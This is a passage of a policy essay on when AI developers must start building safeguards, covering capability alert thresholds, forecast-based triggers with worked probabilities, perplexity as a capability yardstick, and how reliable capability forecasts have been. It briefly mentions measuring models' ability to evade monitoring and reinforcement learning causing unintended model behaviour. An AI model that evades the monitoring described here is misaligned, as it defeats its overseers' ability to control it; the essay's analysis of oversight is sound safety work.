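The cyber alert nevertheless gave useful warning. It had fired by August 2025 at the latest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the CCL when it came out in February 2026. That gap of at least six months is longer than "marginally earlier" suggests and may be enough time to improve a filter. But part of the gap could be due to a change in the CCL. In September 2025, Google replaced the tenfold cost reduction with a broader test of whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale".

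An alert that stays on for successive models also stops being informative. After it first fired, Google needed another way to tell whether the CCL was two years or two months away.

The CBRN alert gave no dependable warning. It first fired for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 1 August 2025). Google could not at first rule out that the same model had already reached the CCL, though further analysis showed that it had not. If it had, the alert would have come at the same time as the danger, as in the example with the test at 594 units.

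Gemini 3 Pro then fell back below the CBRN alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of practical biology and about equally well on one about fixing problems in virology experiments. Google attributes this to its updated framework, which it considers better matched to real-world harm. The old CCL covered models that gave significant help to someone with few resources who wanted to cause mass casualties. The new one covers models whose help in specific scenarios adds expected harm on a severe scale. Flynn and colleagues say that Google sharpened its definitions to single out the most critical threats.

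The new definition may well be better. But a less capable model had set off an alarm that a more capable one did not, and a team that had begun a two-year project because of that alarm might then have lost its budget. Google did keep its CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution.

### Defenders first

In autumn 2026, Google held back two stronger models from general release and gave them to cybersecurity defenders first. On 30 September, Riley (2026) reported the release of Gemini 4 Argon to this group in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Gemini 4 Carbon followed 29 days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

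Google restricts a model's release even when the model has only triggered an alert, so a restricted release does not mean that the model has reached the cyber critical capability level (CCL). The restriction gives more time to improve the public filters and repair vulnerable software, but it does not delay the need to secure the model's weights.

Assessment cycles can also become short. The two models came 29 days apart, so if Google assessed each one fully, a buffer that lasted only until the next assessment would have been about a month long.

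### The zone of ambiguity

All of these designs rely on developers being able to tell when a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic replaced its old policy in February 2026, it reported that this had proved much harder than expected. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not determine whether they had crossed it, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity".

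Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models had become good enough to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't good evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic therefore supported a wet-lab trial, in which people carry out real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic said the length of such studies made the problem worse, because more powerful models are available by the time they end.

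Google has had the same difficulty. To help assess Gemini 3 Pro, it had to use preliminary results from a randomised trial that tested its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated it. Novices worked on a biological task in a real laboratory, some with AI models and a control group with only the internet.

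A late trial is still useful. If it shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave novices little help, a developer can compare that model's scores on the quick tests with the new model's and better judge what the scores mean. But the comparison is less reliable the further ahead the new model is. A trigger that depends on the trial's result will fire only after the company has replaced the model that was tested.

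Smaller delays arise even with ordinary tests. Google ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and outside testers used an earlier version too. Google then checked that the final version had not improved enough to require repeating the full tests. This is a sensible way to save time if the quick check would detect a dangerous improvement.

### Acting on doubt

The developers reply that they don't wait for certainty. Google designates a model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" when the evidence is inconclusive, and applies mitigations accordingly. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed it. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

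These are substantial concessions, because in each case the company accepted costs and annoyed some legitimate users over a danger it had not demonstrated. Acting on doubt also deals well with measurement error. If tests can't distinguish a model just below a threshold from one just above it, treating both as above is the safe choice.

But it works only for safeguards that already exist. Anthropic could activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it had spent much of the previous 20 months preparing them. A company with the same doubts but no safeguards prepared could act on those doubts only by stopping.

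A developer that promises to act when its tests are inconclusive also needs its safeguard earlier. The longer the period of doubt before a model clearly crosses a threshold, the earlier work has to begin. Suppose a model will clearly cross a threshold in December 2028, but the developer's tests can no longer rule this out from March 2028. The developer then needs its safeguard by March, nine months sooner. If the safeguard takes a year to build, the trigger has to fire by March 2027 rather than December 2027.

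### The levels that need the slowest safeguards

For misuse, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against disloyal employees and well-resourced criminals. A company of Google's size may already have most of this security in place, and Google says its security often exceeds the levels it recommends. A short buffer does little harm if the remaining work is mainly building better filters.

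Google recommends different levels for AI research: SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI, at comparable cost. SL4 calls for isolated storage and special hardware. Google's 2024 framework listed AI chips with confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it, among the measures for its top security level. Nobody can add these in the time between a "marginally earlier" alert and the CCL.

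The wording of the first level makes the timing worse. In February 2025, it applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. By April 2026, the definition covered only a model that "has been used" this way, and the example was gone. Under the newer text, a model reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened, by which time SL3 should already be in place.

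Google may base its alert for these levels on its own record of how much AI speeds up its research instead of on test scores, which are probably weaker evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's overall score on research tasks was still substantially below the alert threshold. Eleven months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI was automating some parts of it.

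Google could treat that partial automation as the signal to start work on SL4. If it waits until AI has measurably sped up its research, the faster progress will already be shortening the time it has to obtain the special hardware.

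## Can a trigger act on predicted capability?

A developer that needs three years to build a safeguard cannot wait for a test result, because current models are already past the level at which the alarm should have gone off. It can act on a forecast instead. A forecast-based trigger starts work on a safeguard because a capability will probably arrive soon, before any test has found it. The exact rule is:

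**Start building when the probability that a model crosses the risk threshold within the next T months exceeds p.**

T is still the total delay, E + D + L, but E is now the time between forecasts instead of between rounds of tests. The other number, p, is the chance of being late that the developer will accept. If the forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten, so a developer that starts work just as the probability reaches 10 percent, and builds as fast as planned, will be late about one time in ten.

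### An example with T = 16 months and p = 10 percent

Take the safeguard from the earlier example, which needs 12 months to build, one month to decide and three months between forecasts. In early December 2026, forecasters expect a model to cross the risk threshold in 30 months, in June 2029. That is their median, so they think an earlier date and a later one equally likely. They are also quite unsure, and give about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is between half and twice the median, or 15 to 60 months. If the logarithm of the wait follows a normal curve, their forecast looks like this:

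| By | Months from now | Probability that a model has crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 8 | 3% |
| December 2027 | 12 | 9% |
| April 2028 | 16 | 18% |
| December 2028 | 24 | 37% |
| June 2029 | 30 | 50% |
| December 2030 | 48 | 75% |

A safeguard started now would be ready in April 2028, so that is the relevant row. The probability in that row is 18 percent, above the 10 percent threshold, so the developer has to start today even though the median date is two and a half years away. With this spread, the probability first exceeds 10 percent when the median is 39 months away. If the forecast has not changed in the meantime, the trigger should have fired nine months ago.

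A developer that planned by the median would wait until February 2028 to begin, and would be late half the time.

Now suppose the forecasters keep the same median but are more confident, with a two-thirds chance that the wait is between 20 and 45 months. The probability of a crossing by April 2028 falls to 6 percent, and the developer can wait about three more months. A less confident forecast makes an early crossing more likely, and only an early crossing leaves the developer unprotected. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to start earlier here, although people often treat it as a reason to wait for more evidence.

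### How p and T set the policy

The two numbers come from different places. T is a fact about a safeguard, and engineers can estimate it. The right p depends on how bad it is to be late compared with being early. If the developer waits one more month, it adds a month of lateness in the cases where the capability comes within T months, and saves a month of unneeded protection in all the others. It should therefore start once the probability exceeds

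**p = cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)**

A p of 10 percent is right for a developer that considers a month of lateness nine times as bad as a month of earliness.

The table shows how far away the median date is when the trigger fires, using the wider spread from the example.

| Total delay T | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19 months | 15 months | 11 months | 6 months |
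| 16 months | 50 months | 39 months | 29 months | 16 months |
| 40 months | 125 months | 97 months | 72 months | 40 months |

One forecast can serve several safeguards. In the example, the probability of a crossing within 40 months is 66 percent, so work on a safeguard that takes 40 months should have begun years ago. The probability of a crossing within four months is 0.2 percent, so the developer can leave off a safeguard that only needs switching on and has a total delay of four months.

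A policy has to give both numbers before anyone can check whether a company followed it. A promise to prepare for capabilities the company expects "soon" gives neither.

### What is known before training?

The probability has to come from somewhere, and developers have four main inputs.

| Input | Known before training | Not known before training |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | How many computing operations the run will use, to within a modest error | How much capability the developer will get from them |
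| Scaling laws | Roughly how well the model will predict text, if the training method stays the same | Which skills come with that, and what later training will add |
| Extrapolated test scores | How fast earlier models improved | Whether the trend will hold, and what score is dangerous |
| Expert forecasts | What informed people believe, including about plans that no trend reflects | Whether they are right, and what they have not been told |

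Planned compute gives the longest warning, because companies order chips and electricity well before they start training. For example, if a company plans to run 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second but is busy only 40 percent of the time, the run will use about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Compute has become a worse guide to capability, though. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply there, Vladimir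 Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

A trigger set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, would therefore have missed some frontier models. Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers since June. A lower threshold covers more models, but it will also go out of date if algorithms keep improving.

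**Scaling laws** let developers predict a model's loss from the compute they plan to use. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, the task it learns in pretraining, the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size (the CoRecursive podcast page reproduces their plots). In the simplest form, loss is proportional to C<sup>−b</sup>, where C is compute and b is a small constant. If b is 0.05, close to what they found, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

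A developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. The prediction holds only if the larger model is trained with the same method as the small ones. It also covers only the loss, not the capabilities that would make the model dangerous.

### OpenAI's case for perplexity

OpenAI's leaders want the industry to use perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity carries the same information as loss, since loss is its logarithm. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the best thing to track. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

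OpenAI also published its own scores. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc. These must be logarithms, because a perplexity cannot be lower than 1. If they are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the newest models' to choosing among fewer than 2.3. The scores are low because OpenAI measures them on its own code, which is fairly predictable. Stanciuc describes the skills that appeared as the scores fell, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and, most recently, results on open problems in mathematics.

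For forecasting, the most important feature of the data is a sharp bend. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

Suppose the risk threshold is a score of 0.70 and the best model is at 0.80. At the old pace, the next 0.10 would take four and a half years, and a developer with a total delay of 16 months could wait more than three years before starting. At the new pace, it would take less than eight months, so the developer is already eight months late. A forecaster who trusted the old trend line in January 2026 would have had no reason to expect the faster pace.

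The bend might partly be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and critics pointed out that recent models train more on code, which would raise their scores on a test made of code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this explains the bend but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. Some evidence from open-weight models supports his doubt. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the choice of text made little difference to his results.

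### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using loss as a limit, but his objections matter just as much for a trigger.

His main point is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), another Chinese report, explains that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped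 the weaker model before the stronger one.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the published scores, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology during that period, in July 2025. A trigger based only on perplexity would have had almost no change to detect when it was most needed.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily game the measure by training in a way that makes the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words in the text that contain a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge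 a company that switched to predicting several words at once or changed how it splits text into pieces, since there can be honest reasons for both.

Gaming matters less if a developer uses loss only for its own planning, because it would only be deceiving itself. Gaming becomes a serious problem once loss determines whether a company has to stop or spend money.

He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways nobody intended. A trigger that only starts work on a safeguard gives companies much less reason to do this.

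Pachocki anticipated much of the criticism. He asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses. He also conceded that perplexity is detached from evaluations anyone can act on. This is the hardest of these problems for a forecaster, who may predict next year's loss accurately without knowing whether a model with that loss can help make a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

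### Can perplexity be repaired?

One fix is to combine loss with release date. Ivanov used both to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A simple formula fitted to 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. At the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall.

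As a rough correction, a model with unchanged loss would gain about 9 points over a total delay of 16 months, which is more than eight months of progress at the open-weight frontier. A trigger based on loss therefore has to be set at a weaker level every year, or it will fire later and later. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. His formula also describes existing models, which is easier than predicting new ones.

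Kaplan would track three other measurements alongside loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These match the danger better than loss does, but a developer can measure the first two only after training the model. They improve the forecast for the next model but give little advance information about the current one.

If companies adopted a limit on perplexity, forecasting would get harder. Larsen and colleagues expect companies would keep discovering better algorithms they weren't allowed to use at full scale. Once the limit loosened or someone ignored it, capability could jump well above any trend fitted to the models companies had trained.

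### Extending the line of past scores

The second kind of trend uses test results directly, so it includes the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* page describes how to extend the overall trend into the future and calls the result a "naive forecast", which can be wrong if the pace changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, roughly when reasoning models appeared. A threshold 24 months away at the old pace would be less than 13 months away at the new one. A developer with a total delay of 16 months would then be more than three months late instead of having eight months to spare.

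A single model can also exceed the trend. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic appears to have made half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. A jump like that brings a threshold four months closer, which uses up a quarter of the 16 months.

Another problem is that a smooth curve of average scores can pass the point where the most important dangers begin without any visible change. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative and a higher success rate is only a bonus. The same may be true of designing a weapon.

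### Asking people

Experts can consider information that none of these curves contain, such as a new training method that worked last week or a decision to build a much larger model. They can also judge how a biology score relates to real laboratory work. Their answers already come as probabilities, which the rule requires.

The people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that would have to pay for the safeguard. Outsiders have less of a stake, but they also know less about the models. The wording of the question matters too. The answer to "Will a model reach a critical capability level by April 2028?" depends on the company's judgement of its own model, so forecasters would partly be predicting what managers decide. It is better to ask whether a model will reach a given score on a named test, or whether novices with a model will outperform a control group by a stated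 margin.

None of these inputs is good enough alone, but they have different strengths. Compute plans reach furthest ahead, loss is the easiest to predict, test scores reflect the later stages of training, and experts can connect the scores to harm. A sensible forecast would start from the trends and let experts widen or shift the distribution, with the reasons written down.

### Companies already predict, but late

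OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, came close to a forecast-based trigger. It required stronger security by the time a model reached high risk, and the commitment applied if OpenAI had reached that level or was "forecasted to reach" it. A similar rule restricted development at the critical level. The framework gave no probability or number of months for a forecast, so OpenAI could decide when one counted.

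In the framework, OpenAI also promised investment in "rigorous capability evaluations and forecasting", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, told the US Senate that the team would forecast risks and recommend changes so that the company could plan ahead. The April 2025 revision uses softer language. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* refers to "investing early" in measurement and safeguards but does not specify how early.

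In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that an upcoming model might need stronger safeguards. Each company applied them to a model soon afterwards.

| Notice | Activation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 February 2025: "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 months |
| OpenAI, 18 June 2025: coming models may reach High in biology | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 1 month |
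| OpenAI, 10 December 2025: coming models may reach High in cybersecurity | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.9 months |

OpenAI had given shorter hints before both of its notices. In February 2025, almost five months before it activated the safeguards, it wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. In November 2025, it wrote that it expected models to cross the cybersecurity threshold in the near future, about two and a half months ahead.

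Even five months is far too short to build something like ASL-3, so the notices cannot have started the work. Anthropic's notice came about 17 months after the company defined ASL-3, when its preparations were already well advanced. The notices did give customers, governments and biosecurity researchers some time to react, and they probably helped the companies' own staff finish the work.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of its o3 model to reach High, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development* (2025). He told Axios that the safeguards would need "near perfection", with people able to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). ChatGPT agent came 29 days after OpenAI's biology notice, which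 is too little time for any company to build safeguards to that standard.

OpenAI's notice, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), describes safeguards that the company was already adding in layers and a biodefence summit planned for July. OpenAI wrote that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding how much protection is enough, a statement quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025). This is a good argument against waiting for a disaster, but it doesn't settle how far ahead of a test to begin adding safeguards, because a company that waits for the test result could make the same argument.

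OpenAI now routinely treats models as High capability in biology. It did so for GPT-5.5 and then for a version for life scientists, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* safety report. The forecast that matters now is for the Critical level. OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026 based on evidence from the model itself, not on a forecast.

### Forecasting duties in EU rules

European rules call for predictions in two places. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the condition is met or after learning that it will be met. The reason, according to the Act's preamble, is that companies plan training and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training is complete whether a model will meet the threshold.

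This is a working trigger on a predicted quantity, and it is hard to dispute because it relies only on compute. The run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations described above would pass 10<sup>25</sup> on its third day, and its developer knows this before the run begins. The designation brings duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But a company that decides on a 90-day run and starts it a month later would give the Commission only a few months' warning before release, far less than the time it takes to build strong weight security.

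Companies that sign the Code of Practice make a forecast closer to the one in the worked example. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They also have to state their assumptions and uncertainty.

A signatory that gives a full distribution over dates has therefore already done the difficult half of the work. Under the Code, signatories also describe the safeguards each tier would need, but they don't have to compare the dates with how long those safeguards take to build, or start building at any particular probability. Regulators could add the comparison by asking companies how likely they are to need each safeguard before it is ready.

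### Is a forecast too easy to bend?

It is hard to hold a company to a trigger based on forecasts, and easy for the company to avoid one, because a forecast is a judgement. Others with access to the model can rerun a test, but they can't check a forecast in the same way. If forecasters give a capability a 9 percent chance of arriving early and it does, they were not necessarily wrong, because unlikely things happen.

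In the worked example, the median stayed at June 2029, but narrowing the spread lowered the probability from 18 percent to 6 percent, which was enough to postpone the work. A manager who doesn't want to pay for a secure data centre could argue for the narrower spread in good faith. Pressure can also push forecasts earlier. A security team gets a bigger budget if the danger looks close, and a leading company may welcome alarming forecasts that lead to costly rules for its competitors.

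Triggers based on measured capability also rely on forecasts and judgement. A developer that sets its alarm at 6 percent of the threshold is assuming that capability doubles every four months, but it doesn't have to defend that forecast again when the pace changes. Test results are also open to dispute. Anthropic could not tell whether some of its models had crossed a threshold, and Google's framework allows it to raise an alert threshold after a model has set it off. Still, acting on predicted capability adds a further judgement, so the objection has force.

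Outside forecasters would help with the conflict of interest, but they need to see what the company sees. That is becoming more realistic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor, among other things, how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI. They could also give a probability every quarter. However, access alone won't make forecasters agree, since METR's researchers had unusually deep access in 2026 and were still unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

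**Rules fixed in advance** leave less room for argument. The company would publish p and T, the data it uses, and how it combines different forecasts. The method of combining them can decide whether a trigger fires. If three forecasters give 6, 9 and 18 percent, a 10 percent trigger fires if the company uses their average (11 percent) but not if it uses their median (9 percent). The company should also have the same people predict results that arrive within months, such as the next model's test scores, so that everyone can see how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

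A fixed formula can also become inaccurate. One fitted to OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of seven in 2026, so the rules need to specify when to refit the trend and who may do it. For perplexity limits, Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors and a third party to settle disputes, and a forecast-based trigger would need the same.

The exact probability matters less if a company starts with low-cost steps. It can split a safeguard into an inexpensive part, such as design work, early hiring and talks with chip makers, and an expensive part, such as construction. Suppose a month of lateness is nine times as bad as a month of early construction, and the preparations cost a tenth as much as construction. A month of lateness is then 90 times as bad as preparing a month too soon, so the right p for the preparations is about 1 percent. With the wide spread and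 a total delay of 16 months, that trigger fires when the median date is still about six and a half years away. Few people who expect a dangerous capability at all would put it much later than that, so a dispute over whether the probability is 9 or 11 percent hardly affects whether to prepare.

The dispute does matter for expensive safeguards. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a secure data centre needs a forecast that can withstand scrutiny from people who would rather not pay. If the safeguard takes three years, the company will not get a test result in time to use instead of the forecast.

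## How reliable are forecasts of dangerous capability?

Forecasts of AI capability can be fairly accurate a few months ahead, but nobody has shown that they work over the three years or more that the slowest safeguards need. In the clearest case involving biological risk, most forecasters were wrong by about five years or more. Extrapolating trends has been more accurate over short periods, but the pace of progress has changed several times since 2024.

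### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how each of 13 scenarios for AI capability would change that risk.

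In one scenario, an AI model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists on questions matched to their expertise.

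Most participants expected that AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio, one of the test's developers, and found that o3 had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

The mistake matters because the same experts thought this capability was dangerous. Their median estimate of the annual epidemic risk was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team. They also thought safeguards would help a great deal. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. A government that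 used the median forecast to schedule the screening law would have thought it had at least five years.

This is only one test, though, and o3's score doesn't show that a novice could make a virus with its help. The forecasters misjudged when a model would pass the test, but the danger itself may come later. The institute also says the experts underestimated *current* models, so part of their error was about what models could already do. A developer can easily correct that part by running the test on the newest models and showing forecasters the scores before asking when a model will reach the threshold.

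### Do better forecasters help?

Choosing different forecasters may not improve accuracy much. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the institute's forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

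Those questions ran for up to three years, about as long as it takes to build a slow safeguard. It is less clear whether forecasters who are accurate over three years are also accurate over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it will be able to compare short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years only as its questions for 2030 resolve.

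Standing panels may produce a better record because they are surveyed repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel's eighth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included questions about artificial general intelligence and near-term progress on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. It was also the first to repeat a question from the panel's start in summer 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

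The time-horizon question is the most useful of these for a trigger, because its answer comes soon enough to check which forecasts were right. The decision whether to build a secure data centre has to be made before anyone can score a forecast for 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked forecasters about outcomes closer to the danger than a quiz score. It surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists during a trial of whether AI helps novices with real laboratory work. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, it also planned to record in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. A developer could do the same for its triggers by having forecasters commit beforehand to what a bad result would mean, which would leave managers less room to explain it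 away.

### How far ahead do trends work?

Statistical forecasts avoid some of these problems, since anyone can rerun them on old data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The best ones fitted a straight line from a model's release date to a measure of its overall ability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to its score on a particular benchmark.

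The comparison covered 38 models, sorted by date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the earliest group and used to predict the next, then refitted with that group included to predict the one after. The typical error in predicting the leading models' scores was 8 percentage points with the best method and almost 20 with the worst. On a benchmark where scores rise by 4 points a month, an 8-point error makes the predicted date of reaching a given score wrong by two months.

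That is good enough to time a filter, but some of the test periods were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence of how the methods perform over longer periods. Their long-range forecasts were very uncertain. They expected AI agents to match human experts on a set of AI research tasks around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. To have a safeguard with a total delay of 40 months ready by then, work on it would have to start between April 2022 and January 2030.

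METR's time horizon gives a longer record. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared four later models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with that trend and found that each reached its horizon one to three months earlier than predicted. A developer that had used the trend to decide when to start a safeguard that takes a year to build would have finished about one to three months late.

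The error has grown since then. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Fits over longer periods give slower growth, with doubling times of 5.5 months or more. But if the tenfold rate is right, a developer still using the seven-month figure would underestimate the horizon by a factor of 3 after one year and a factor of 28 after three years.

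Other forecasts have predicted capabilities too early. Naam found that extrapolated horizons were far longer than the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. Naam also found that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, were more than 110 times as long as the companies' internal ones. Much of that gap may exist because real work is messier than a benchmark, so it doesn't prove that the scenario's growth rate was wrong. But a company that used the scenario to decide when AI could do its researchers' jobs would have started preparing years early.

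Agreement between extrapolations is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the public data and found only seven AI systems in both its table of resources, such as computing power, and its table of capabilities. Most of the substantive measurements came from a single programme. If that programme's tests are misleading, forecasts that look independent will all be wrong in the same direction.

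### What breaks a trend?

A trend continues only while its causes stay the same, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives this caveat for its own three-year extrapolation.

The drivers had already changed in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. They did more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't been training models for that setting.

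Progress can therefore speed up in the skills companies train for without speeding up in others. A developer that tracks a general index may miss a faster trend in hacking, and one that tracks hacking may raise a false alarm about biology.

The timing of speedups also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) breaks Epoch AI's index down by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025, then roughly doubled too. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale training for reasoning. The data are sparse, but if the reading is right, Anthropic had about a year's notice that its old trend might not last. A developer whose rival has just sped up should consider forecasting at the rival's pace.

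### OpenAI's loss in 2026

The sharpest known break in a trend is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain found has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. The factor depends on how the trend lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten.

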